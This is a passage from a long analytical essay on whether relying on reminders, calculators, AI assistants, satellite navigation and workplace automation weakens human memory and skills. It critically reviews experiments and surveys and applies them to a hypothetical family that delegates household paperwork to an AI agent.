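The 15% score reflects a failure to store the second set of pairs, which the students had studied expecting reminders, rather than damage to their memory. In three experiments reported in *Great Expectations* (Peper and Ball, 2025), participants had reminders for three rounds and none in the fourth. Those warned of the change before they studied the fourth round's words put in more effort and remembered more than those who still expected reminders. Three rounds of help had not stopped the warned participants from trying harder when they needed to.

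Peper and Ball compared two groups that had both used reminders, so their result can't rule out a smaller loss of capacity in both. Scarampi and Gilbert tested that possibility more directly and found that using reminders had no effect on how well people later remembered without them, at least in the short term.

These results make advance notice valuable to the household. If the company announces in March that the agent will stop in June, the couple can start keeping track of the bills that arrive in between, though this won't help with contracts the agent has already signed.

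Gilbert and colleagues think fears about long-term harm from reminders are overstated, because people infer lasting damage from short experiments. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to reassuring results, since three years of reminders might harm memory even if an hour of them does not.

### Learning from an AI summary

An agent also takes over some of the reading. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025) in which people learned about a topic using either Google search or an AI tool, then wrote advice for a friend without help. Those who had used AI spent less time learning, learned less, and felt less ownership of what they knew. Their advice was shorter and more like other people's, and readers rated it as less helpful. Melumad and Yun attribute these differences to the fact that people who search have to open links and put the information together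 themselves, while an AI summary does this for them.

The same could happen to the couple when they pick a policy from the agent's comparison. They may choose well but be unable to explain to their daughter why that policy was better than the others.

Melumad and Yun tested people on the topic they had just studied and didn't give them a second one to learn without AI, so the results don't show that using AI makes people worse at learning about insurance. The comparison with search is also relevant only if people would otherwise have done the reading. Many households let a policy renew without looking at it, and for them a summary might be an improvement. Cash and colleagues note that AI can also find information people wouldn't have found on their own.

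### Technology use and ageing

In a meta-analysis of older adults, Benge and Scullin (2025) found that those who used more digital technology had less cognitive decline. This is the opposite of what should eventually appear in long-term users if relying on devices wore down the capacity to remember. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Get the unbalance right* when they call worries about long-term harm mainly speculative.

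People with healthier minds may be more likely to use technology, so the association doesn't show that technology protects people. Somebody in the early stages of dementia may stop using a smartphone years before a diagnosis. A hypothetical group of 1,000 older people shows how large the resulting gap can be. In this group, 800 are healthy and 200 have unnoticed early memory problems. Over the next few years, 5% of the healthy people and 50% of the others decline, whether or not they use technology.

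| | Use technology | Don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy at the start | 600 | 200 |
| Early memory problems | 50 | 150 |
| Number who later decline | 55 of 650 (8%) | 85 of 350 (24%) |

In the example, users decline at about a third of the rate of non-users, even though technology has no effect on anyone. Money and education can create a similar gap. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, reviewed 565 studies and concluded that socioeconomic and environmental factors often drive both technology use and cognitive outcomes. Researchers can adjust for income, schooling and known illnesses, but adjusting for an undetected memory problem is much harder.

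The same difficulty affects evidence of harm, since people with poor memories may rely more on their phones. Studies that follow the same people over time can help establish which came first, but only two of the 22 recent AI papers that Žnidarič and colleagues found had any part that lasted for weeks.

The ageing studies make it harder to argue that ordinary use of computers and phones causes a large general decline in memory. They are weaker evidence about agents, because people who use technology often still do the task themselves. A retired person who pays bills through a banking app has to remember that they are due, check the amounts and learn new menus after updates. Someone whose agent pays the bills does none of this but would still count as a technology user.

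## Trials that take away the calculator or the AI

In the experiments with reminders and word lists, people lost help with remembering. An agent also reasons for its user, for example by calculating a refund or deciding which of two policies is better value. To study this kind of help, researchers have some people practise with a calculator or an AI and others practise alone, then test everyone unaided. Most of the AI trials were randomised, so they are better evidence about cause and effect than the studies of technology and ageing. But most participants were still learning the material, and they had the AI for minutes or weeks rather than years.

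### Calculators in the classroom

Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of calculators in school mathematics. In almost every year group, pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons maintained or improved their paper-and-pencil skills. The exception was the American fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where regular calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills.

Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, updated this work with 53 studies and again found that pupils with calculators maintained or improved their skills. The advantage was clearest when the tests allowed calculators, which is weak evidence of what pupils can do without one. When the tests excluded them, the results were mixed, but calculator use didn't hinder the pupils. Ellington also looked for evidence that skills last, but found too little for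 a statistically significant result.

Teachers kept teaching these pupils arithmetic and added the calculator to the lessons. The couple with the agent have nobody to set them exercises in reading an electricity bill. The calculator studies therefore apply better to a family that uses an agent but still does some of the work by hand.

The effect of a calculator also depends on how much a pupil already knows. In an experiment described by Vanderbilt University (2008), Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz found that pupils who knew few multiplication facts did better on later tests if they had worked out the answers themselves, while a calculator could help those with a strong foundation. If household administration works similarly, the daughter has more to lose from using the agent than the parent who did the paperwork for a decade.

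### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems online in about 13 minutes. The easiest took one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the hardest took three. Just over half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar disappeared for the last three problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their score.

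People who had started with the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The AI group also skipped more of these problems, 20% compared with 11%.

This gap is hard to interpret because the researchers removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who couldn't do fractions would be removed if they worked alone, but could stay in by copying from the AI. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI.

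At the same rate of exclusion, the AI group would have lost about 50 people, 44 more than it did. Suppose those 44 solved none of the last three problems, and the rest of the AI group did as well as the people who worked alone. The AI group would then have averaged 56%, almost exactly its actual score. That assumption is extreme, but the uneven exclusions alone could account for the whole gap.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first tried three one-step problems without help. The researchers decided whom to exclude based on these problems, which removed similar shares of the two groups (11.7% with AI and 12.9% without). People without AI had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, so both groups lost something from their screens before the test.

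The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. After one unaided question, 201 people answered five about pairs of short texts, with or without GPT-5, and then three more without it.

| Unaided test | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
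| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The better-designed fractions experiment found a much smaller gap, about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The gap is probably real, since it also appeared among people who had solved all three opening problems (78% against 85%). But the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

Missed practice could explain the result for fractions. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already come up during practice. People working alone had tried to solve it then and had seen the solution if they got it wrong. Many of the others had probably copied the answer.

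This explanation is less convincing for reading, because five questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about how to read. Lower effort fits better, because people who had used AI skipped more questions. The researchers counted answers given in under five seconds as skips. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working unaided feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments didn't measure either process.

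If the explanation is right, it concerns the couple's willingness more than their skill. These participants lost nothing by giving up, whereas the couple could lose hundreds of pounds by not contesting a wrong charge. But contesting it might take an afternoon, while solving a fraction problem takes a minute or two.

The participants also took the test immediately after losing the AI, and nobody tested them again. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of daily use could build up over months or years and be hard to reverse, but say they don't know whether the effect they measured lasts even for hours.

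### People who took answers and people who took hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people with AI how they had used it.

| Use of the AI in experiment 2 | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

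People who took hints did about as well as people who had no AI, and those who took answers did worst. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. People who ignored it solved 89% of the problems (third row of the table), compared with 77% for people who never had it. They couldn't have learned fractions from an AI they didn't use, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, although the three easy opening problems didn't reveal a significant difference.

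Liu and colleagues also report that the answer-takers scored 11 percentage points lower on the test than on the opening problems, while people without AI stayed about level. The test was harder, so this drop may not mean that the answer-takers lost skill. The opening problems all took one step, but one of the three test problems took two steps and another took three. People without AI may have stayed level because practice made up for the extra difficulty, and the answer-takers had less practice.

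### A chatbot that answers and a tutor that hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the high-school trial that Cash and colleagues discuss, in which students were randomly assigned different types of help. It took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic from the course, the students practised, and they then took an exam without books or laptops.

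During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor that ran on the same model. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without help |
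|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook average plus the effect that Bastani and colleagues estimated. The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five points out of 100. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better or worse in the exam, so their higher practice scores were not a sign of extra learning.

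When the researchers gave GPT-4 the practice problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its logic errors lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems, so there is little evidence that they misled students beyond the practice session. Arithmetic errors should have been easier for students to catch, yet they lowered practice scores by about as much as logic errors did. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students were copying answers without working through them. The students' messages support this, since the most common one simply asked for the answer.

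A more accurate chatbot would therefore not solve the problem. The AI in the fractions experiments already had the correct solution every time. The copied arithmetic errors also suggest that people can overlook a mistake they have the skill to spot. The couple could approve a bill with the wrong total even though either of them could add it up correctly.

### Tests days and weeks later

Students in the Turkish trial took each exam right after practising. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited 45 days before giving students a surprise test. At a Brazilian university, 120 business students had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk about a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT and half could not. On the test, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right and the other group 68.5%.

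Only 85 of the students took the test, although the two groups lost similar numbers. Barcaui didn't check whether the second group avoided AI, but any cheating there would probably have narrowed the gap. A bigger issue is that the ChatGPT group spent less time on the work, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. After adjusting for this, Barcaui still found a gap of 6.5 percentage points.

Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. The study can't show this, because the students took no test at the start of the 45 days. For the forgetting curves, Barcaui assumed that everyone began at 100%, but the students who used ChatGPT may have learned less in the first place.

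A trial at Middlebury College in the United States had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. More of the students with AI access cheated on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third of the initial gain.

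Time spent on the task may explain much of the difference between these two trials. At Middlebury, both groups worked for nearly the whole session, and the students with AI wrote less and read more. In Brazil, students with ChatGPT could stop early and did so. Contractor and Reyes raise the possibility that AI helps people learn more per hour but leads them to put in fewer hours. Families use an agent to spend less time on paperwork, so the Brazilian result is probably the better guide to what will happen to them.

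How students used the AI also seems to matter. Among the Middlebury students who used it, about half worked with it, for example by asking it to explain concepts, and about a third had it do the work for them. The second group wrote better essays while they had AI, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without it. As in the fractions experiment, students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could be responsible. An agent that renews the couple's car insurance overnight is much closer to doing the work for them, and they will get an explanation only if they ask.

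Contractor and Reyes also pooled their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from trials in which the AI could do the practice for the learner.

Contractor and Reyes also describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who had an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Their existing programming skills didn't make up for what they hadn't learned about the library. Similarly, the parent may remember how to compare electricity prices but have learned nothing about a type of tariff introduced while the agent was in charge.

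### Assisted scores as a guide to unassisted ones

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well performance with help predicts performance without it. For example, a family whose bills have all been paid correctly for three years with help might assume that it could manage them alone. In the study, 124 American graduates solved puzzles that required putting six objects in order according to five rules. They worked alone, then spent 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions, then worked alone again.

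In the middle phase, one group had no help. The other two could click a button to reveal where one object belonged, but this reduced the point they earned for solving the puzzle. The deduction was 0.1 points for one group and 0.18 points for the other. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave a correct position.

In the final phase, people who had asked for help correctly placed 3.42 objects per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The researchers also predicted everyone's final performance from the middle phase. On average, their predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had asked for help and too low by 0.15 for the others.

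Weaker solvers may have asked for help more often, so this comparison doesn't show that the help held them back. The difference between the randomly assigned groups was less striking. All three were about equally accurate in the final phase, but the group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI and 87 for the group with expensive help.

Everyone had taken an unaided test at the start, so Wu and colleagues could also measure how much each group had changed. The group without AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. Even the largest difference between groups was only weakly significant, so cheap help at most slowed people's improvement. People who spent more of their time working independently tended to improve more, and once the researchers accounted for this, the number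 of times people asked for help made little difference.

Macnamara and colleagues predicted that people who work with AI would fail to notice what it does to their skills, and the evidence from the classroom trials is mixed. In Turkey, students with the open chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less, and students with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better. At Middlebury, students who had used AI estimated that it had raised their scores by 3.8 percentage points, close to the true figure of 5.1. Those who hadn't used it guessed it would have added 25 points. None of these students was judging whether a skill they already had was declining, which may be harder to notice than a poor exam result.

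### Four weeks of judging the news with AI

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for a month. In three sessions two weeks apart, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of any mistakes, and then judged new items alone.

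The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the news items they discussed with it. When they judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They had got worse at spotting fake news, while their judgement of real news hardly changed.

Adults already have some ability to judge news before they enter a study, so this study comes closer than the classroom trials to measuring the loss of an existing skill. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) points out that it is hard to say what caused the decline, because there was no group without AI. People might, for example, have become bored by the third session and made less effort with or without a chatbot.

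The judgements that people made at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, are also evidence against a lasting loss. These were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains part of the steeper fall within sessions, and that people partly recovered before the next one. If so, the household's first evening without the agent would be a poor guide to how the couple will cope a fortnight later.

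### Missed practice and lost skill

Trattner warns that people who score below a group that practised have not necessarily got worse. This applies to most of these trials, because both groups started with little knowledge of the material. The gaps between them are better evidence that people didn't learn a skill than that they lost one. The reading experiment is harder to classify. The adults could already read, but they were tested immediately after the AI was removed, so the result can't distinguish a lost skill from a brief dip.

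Studies of longer use can be ambiguous too. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Contractor and Reyes add that the drop in exam scores was concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that the AI had done it. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the result depends on stronger assumptions than a trial would need. They also had new material to learn throughout, so lower exam scores don't show that they had lost what they knew before.

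The trials are therefore most relevant to the daughter. If the agent plans every trip and fills in every form between her sixteenth and nineteenth birthdays, she misses the practice that would have taught her to do these things, and the Turkish exam results suggest that watching correct answers appear is a poor replacement. For the parent, the trials support the narrower prediction that someone who delegates everything won't learn whatever changes in the meantime, such as a new tariff or a redesigned claims process. They don't show how much of a decade's experience would survive three years of disuse, because none of them started with people who had that much experience and then stopped them from using it.

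## Studies of navigation with and without satellite guidance

To learn how well a skill survives disuse, researchers need people who once did something well and then let a machine do it for years. Drivers who use satellite navigation (GPS) come fairly close, because many could find their way around before they had it and some have relied on it ever since. But nobody has randomly assigned drivers to years of GPS use, so most of the long-term evidence compares people who chose to use it a lot with people who chose to use it less.

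### Routes, mental maps and unfamiliar places

People can know a route without knowing the area. A commuter who turns left at the petrol station and right at the church can get to work, but may be unable to point towards home from the office or find a way round a closed road. Both tasks require a mental map, which is knowledge of where places lie in relation to each other. Wayfinding is the ability to choose and follow a route to a destination, including in an unfamiliar town.

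Turn-by-turn guidance takes over choosing the route and keeping track of position. Drivers still pass landmarks, so they may learn the route, but they have less reason to work out where those landmarks are in relation to each other, and they get no practice at planning routes.

Knowing a household's current arrangements is like having a mental map, while comparing policies from unfamiliar insurers is more like finding one's way in a new town.

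### What guided walkers remember

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) summarises an early experiment by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues in which 66 people walked to six places in a city. Each route was between 157 and 325 yards long and had three turns. Twenty-two people used a phone with GPS and 23 used a paper map. A researcher took the rest along each route once before they walked it alone.

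The GPS users walked further and more slowly than the map users, stopped more often, and drew poorer sketch maps of the routes afterwards. People who had walked the route with a researcher did best. Some of these findings may be out of date, because the devices were unfamiliar and their screens were often too small to show the walker and the destination together.

Later experiments more often found that guidance helps people during the trip. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), a review of 23 studies, describes one by Münzer and colleagues in which people with GPS made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or compass but learned the layout less well. The Turkish students with the open chatbot showed the same pattern.

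However, the evidence on what people remember is mixed. Six experiments in the review compared what guided and unguided people knew about an area afterwards. Guided people did worse in two, about the same in two and better in two. The two results that favour guidance are weak. In one, people could still use GPS during the test. In the other, guided people drew more paths on their maps than people who had asked for directions, but no more landmarks.

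People may remember less partly because they look at the screen instead of the street, but spoken directions can have a similar effect. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulated driving task in which people who heard turn-by-turn instructions recognised fewer scenes and took longer when they tried to repeat the route. Having no decisions to make may matter as much as looking away. If so, a couple who only approve the agent's proposals would remember little about them, even if they read every message.

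These experiments measured what people learned about one place on one occasion, so they are evidence of a failure to learn. To find out whether guidance also weakens an existing ability, researchers have to test people who have used GPS for years somewhere new, without it.

### Fifty drivers in two virtual mazes

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 adults aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Interviewers asked how many hours a week each person used GPS and how this had changed over the years, then estimated the person's lifetime total.

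The drivers explored two virtual mazes, in which paths led from a central platform towards mountains, trees and other landmarks. In the 12-path maze, they saw the paths in pairs and learned which one in each pair led to a hidden object. Someone can do this by following a rule, such as "when I see the pyramids, go left", or by learning exactly where the path lies in relation to the pyramids. The second strategy builds a mental map and depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

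To tell the strategies apart, Dahmani and Bohbot paired the paths differently but left the objects where they were. The path just right of the pyramids might change from the left-hand path of its pair to the right-hand one, so people who had learned "go left" chose the wrong path. Everyone took this test twice, which also showed whether they learned from their mistakes.

In the eight-path maze, people collected objects from four open paths and then had to find the rest in the four paths that barriers had blocked. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and explained how they had solved it.

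About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited everyone back. They hadn't planned this when the study began, and many participants had moved away or were unreachable, so only 13 returned. The table shows how GPS use correlated with scores at the first visit, and how GPS use between visits correlated with the change in scores. A correlation of 0 means no link, and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. Asterisks mark the results that Dahmani and Bohbot counted as statistically significant.

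| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 people) | GPS hours since first visit and change in score (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-paired paths, first test | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| Re-paired paths, second test | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Quality of the map drawn | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Use of a mental-map strategy | −0.20* | −0.27 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |
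| Rounds needed to learn the 12-path maze | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Rounds needed to learn the eight-path maze | −0.12 | 0.16 |

At the first visit, people who had used GPS for more hours noticed fewer landmarks, drew poorer maps and were less likely to use a mental-map strategy. All these links are weak. The strongest explains about 7% of the variation in how many landmarks people noticed. In a sample of 50, a correlation normally has to be about 0.28 or stronger to be significant in a two-sided test, and no correlation in the first column is that strong. Dahmani and Bohbot used a one-sided test, which is more lenient, because they had predicted harm.

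Heavy users also learned both mazes about as quickly as light users. They could find the objects, but some seem to have used a rule that stopped working when the layout changed. A parent who remembers how to renew car insurance with their old insurer could have similar trouble with a new one whose process is different.

The correlations among the 13 returning drivers are larger but much less certain. For the strongest, −0.68, the data are compatible with anything from −0.91 to −0.10. Among the 50, GPS use was linked to the first test with re-paired paths but not the second, while among the 13 it was linked to the second but not the first. The results for maps and landmarks were more consistent, but a correlation doesn't show how much anyone got worse. Heavy users may have stayed at the same level while light users improved because they had seen the mazes before.

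### Whether GPS use caused the decline

Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS use probably led to the decline in spatial memory. They argue that if people used GPS more because poor spatial memory got them lost, heavy users would rate their own sense of direction as poor, and they didn't (r = 0.07).

The argument works only if self-ratings reflect ability, and in this study they hardly did. The ratings had no significant link with any score in the eight-path maze. In the 12-path maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse once the paths were re-paired. A driver could therefore have a poor spatial memory, use GPS everywhere, and still report a good sense of direction. At the follow-up, the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating was 0.29, but the interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be almost anything.

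A third factor could also be responsible. Drivers who take little interest in their surroundings might use GPS more and notice fewer landmarks, with neither habit causing the other. Random assignment would have controlled for such a factor, but a questionnaire about sense of direction doesn't. Dahmani and Bohbot state the harm as fact in their title, but in their discussion they caution against strong conclusions because the correlations could be spurious.

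Topete and colleagues point out that GPS use and poor navigation could each cause the other. People who doubt their ability to navigate may use GPS more, get less practice and become less able. In the team's two studies, with 249 people in total, those who felt more dependent on GPS reported a poorer sense of direction and, in the study that tested it, were worse at learning a new layout. The studies can't separate the two effects.

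Topete and colleagues also found that people of all abilities used GPS less in places they knew, and that they most often used it to check travel times and traffic. Hours of GPS use are a rough measure of delegation, since a driver who leaves it on to avoid traffic jams may already know the way. Hours spent using a personal agent would be just as hard to interpret.

### Why the meta-analysis found no effect on wayfinding

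Miola and colleagues combined the results of 18 studies, including Dahmani and Bohbot's. They considered knowledge of an environment, wayfinding, and people's ratings of their own sense of direction separately.

| Outcome | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
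| Wayfinding | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

In the review, GPS use was associated with slightly poorer knowledge of the environment and a lower opinion of one's own sense of direction, but had no significant link with wayfinding. The wayfinding result is weak evidence that people keep the skill, because eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS. Tests of environmental knowledge usually came afterwards, when the guidance was off. The two results are compatible because people with GPS can reach their destination without learning much about the area.

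Another reason for caution is that the interval for wayfinding is wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The tasks also varied greatly, from driving on real roads to escaping from a maze. Miola and colleagues judged more than two-thirds of the 23 studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias, and they note a lack of evidence on wayfinding without GPS.

Miola and colleagues describe one experiment that tested people before and after an extended period of guidance. Fajnerová and colleagues had people use GPS in augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week over three months. Compared with a group without the aid, they became no worse at finding efficient routes or judging directions. This experiment suits the question better than a survey of drivers, but Miola and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high, and three hours a week leaves plenty of time to navigate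 unaided.

A later study by Ishikawa was less reassuring. As Topete and colleagues describe it, people who had used in-car navigation more over the years took less efficient routes and remembered them less well, even after allowing for sense of direction and other spatial abilities. But the test had only three trials, and the participants had chosen how much to use GPS.

### Older drivers who use GPS

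In a larger study, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 895 people aged 65 or over and tested their memory and spatial orientation online. Frequent GPS users rated their own orientation lower than other participants rated theirs, but frequency of use was not linked to test scores. If years of guidance caused a large loss of spatial ability, a sample this size should probably have shown it, although the study didn't measure lifetime use.

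GPS users drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for non-users. Among people with poor wayfinding ability, those with GPS drove more than those without it. People who drive a lot have more reason to use GPS, so these differences don't prove that GPS helps anyone keep driving. But if it does, some older drivers would otherwise stay at home and get no navigation practice. Similarly, an agent may give someone practice managing a bank account they would otherwise hand over to a relative.

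### London taxi drivers

London's licensed taxi drivers have had far more navigation practice than most people. To qualify, trainees memorise about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station, which usually takes three to four years. In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) tested 79 trainees at the start and 59 of them again three to four years later, along with 31 men who weren't training. By then, 39 of the 59 had qualified.

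The groups were alike at the start in memory, intelligence and brain structure. By the second visit, the back part of the hippocampus had grown only in the trainees who qualified. Because Woollett and Maguire scanned the same people before and after training, this is much better evidence that practice changes the brain than a comparison of drivers with non-drivers. The trainees who qualified had studied for about 35 hours a week, which comes to nearly 6,000 hours in total, and those who did not qualify had studied for about 17 hours a week, or about 2,600 hours in total.

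In *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills in humans elicit changes* (2025), people took a much shorter course, learning a virtual city over ten two-hour sessions. They showed changes in the brain networks they used for the task, but not in brain structure. All 27 who completed the course learned the first two districts, and 19 reached the fourth.

Brain growth is also a poor measure of what somebody knows. The trainees who failed to qualify had no detectable growth, but both they and the successful trainees were better than the untrained men at judging distances between London landmarks. In the general population, the relationship between hippocampal volume and navigation is unclear. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* (2020) cites a study of 90 people that found no association. Scanning the parent's brain after three years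 with an agent would therefore reveal little about whether they could still compare two electricity tariffs.

*London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (Maguire, Woollett and Spiers, 2006) compared taxi drivers, who choose their own routes, with bus drivers, who follow set ones. The two groups were matched for driving experience and stress. Taxi drivers had more grey matter towards the back of the hippocampus and less at the front, and these differences increased with years on the job only among taxi drivers. Driving alone doesn't seem to produce the change, as one would expect if choosing the route is what matters. But the bus drivers had never memorised London, so their results don't show what happens to people who stop navigating for themselves.

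The evidence on what happens when taxi drivers stop working comes from a small study of retired drivers by Woollett, Spiers and Maguire (2009). According to Woollett and Maguire, the retired drivers showed the opposite pattern of brain volume and memory from working drivers, which hints that the changes reverse when people no longer need the knowledge. In a doctoral thesis, *Plasticity in the Human Hippocampus*, Woollett (2010) called this "preliminary evidence of reverse plasticity".

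The study compared retired drivers with working ones instead of following the same drivers into retirement, so the groups may have differed before anyone retired. For example, drivers with failing memories may retire earlier. Even if the brain changes do reverse after retirement, that wouldn't show how hard it would be for a retired driver to relearn the streets, and the Bjorks' theory predicts that relearning them would be much faster than learning them the first time.

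The reversal might also be partly a benefit. In the 2011 study, newly qualified drivers were worse than the untrained men at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour. Woollett and Maguire report that this kind of memory returned to normal in the retired drivers. Giving up a demanding skill may free some capacity for other things, although nobody has shown that household paperwork takes nearly as much memory as learning London's streets.

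Taxi drivers also illustrate the difference between a general skill and knowledge of one place. In *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, Woollett and Maguire (2010) found that taxi drivers learned an unfamiliar town better than other people but had more difficulty learning a new district that they had to fit into the London they already knew. The parent might likewise manage unfamiliar paperwork well, such as a first mortgage, and still find it hard to update their outdated knowledge of the family's insurance.

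### How far navigation resembles household administration

People get far more practice at navigation than at paperwork. Most drivers still make some trips without guidance, if only to the supermarket, and can practise several times a week. If an agent handles three annual insurance renewals in a row, the parent hasn't done the task for nearly four years when the next one is due, and has had few other occasions to use the same skills.

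A driver with GPS is also present for the whole journey and can learn a little from the streets, whereas the couple may see nothing of a renewal. Even the bus driver, who doesn't choose the route, knows where the bus went. Studies of GPS could therefore easily underestimate how much a household fails to learn while an agent is in charge.

A family usually has time to look things up, unlike someone lost on a motorway at night. Even if GPS does weaken spatial memory, delegation wouldn't necessarily have a similar effect on tasks that people can do from written instructions.

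Drivers have other advantages over the couple, though. They usually notice a wrong turn when they fail to arrive, while the couple may get no warning of a mistake. If a driver's GPS fails after three years, nearly all the streets will be where they were, but few of the couple's old contracts may still be in force.

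## Workplaces where automation was switched off

Some employers have unintentionally tested whether people can take back a task they had handed to automation. They removed a system that experienced staff had used for years, and the staff had to do the work themselves while clients depended on the result. Laboratory trials rarely combine these conditions. Studies of drivers who rely on GPS also reveal little about this, because the drivers seldom have to give it up.

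### Accountants who lost their software

The closest workplace parallel to household administration comes from a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees, where managers removed a program that the accountants relied on. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) described what happened next. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account based on 25 interviews.

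The program dealt with fixed assets, which are things a company owns and uses for years, such as buildings, cars and machinery. Accountants record the value these assets lose each year as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation in its tax return, and somebody has to keep track of the difference, or it grows from year to year and becomes very hard to trace.

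Accountants entered each item's cost and depreciation method into the program. The program calculated the figures for the accounts and for tax, produced a form that matched the tax office's own, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its vendor updated it whenever the law changed. Like a personal agent, it took over nearly the whole task. The 2018 paper says the firm used it for over a decade, but the more detailed 2023 paper dates its introduction to 2008 and its removal to 2015, a span of seven years.

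Managers removed the fixed-assets software because they wanted a single accounting system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in Excel. They often didn't know how to calculate it or where to report it.

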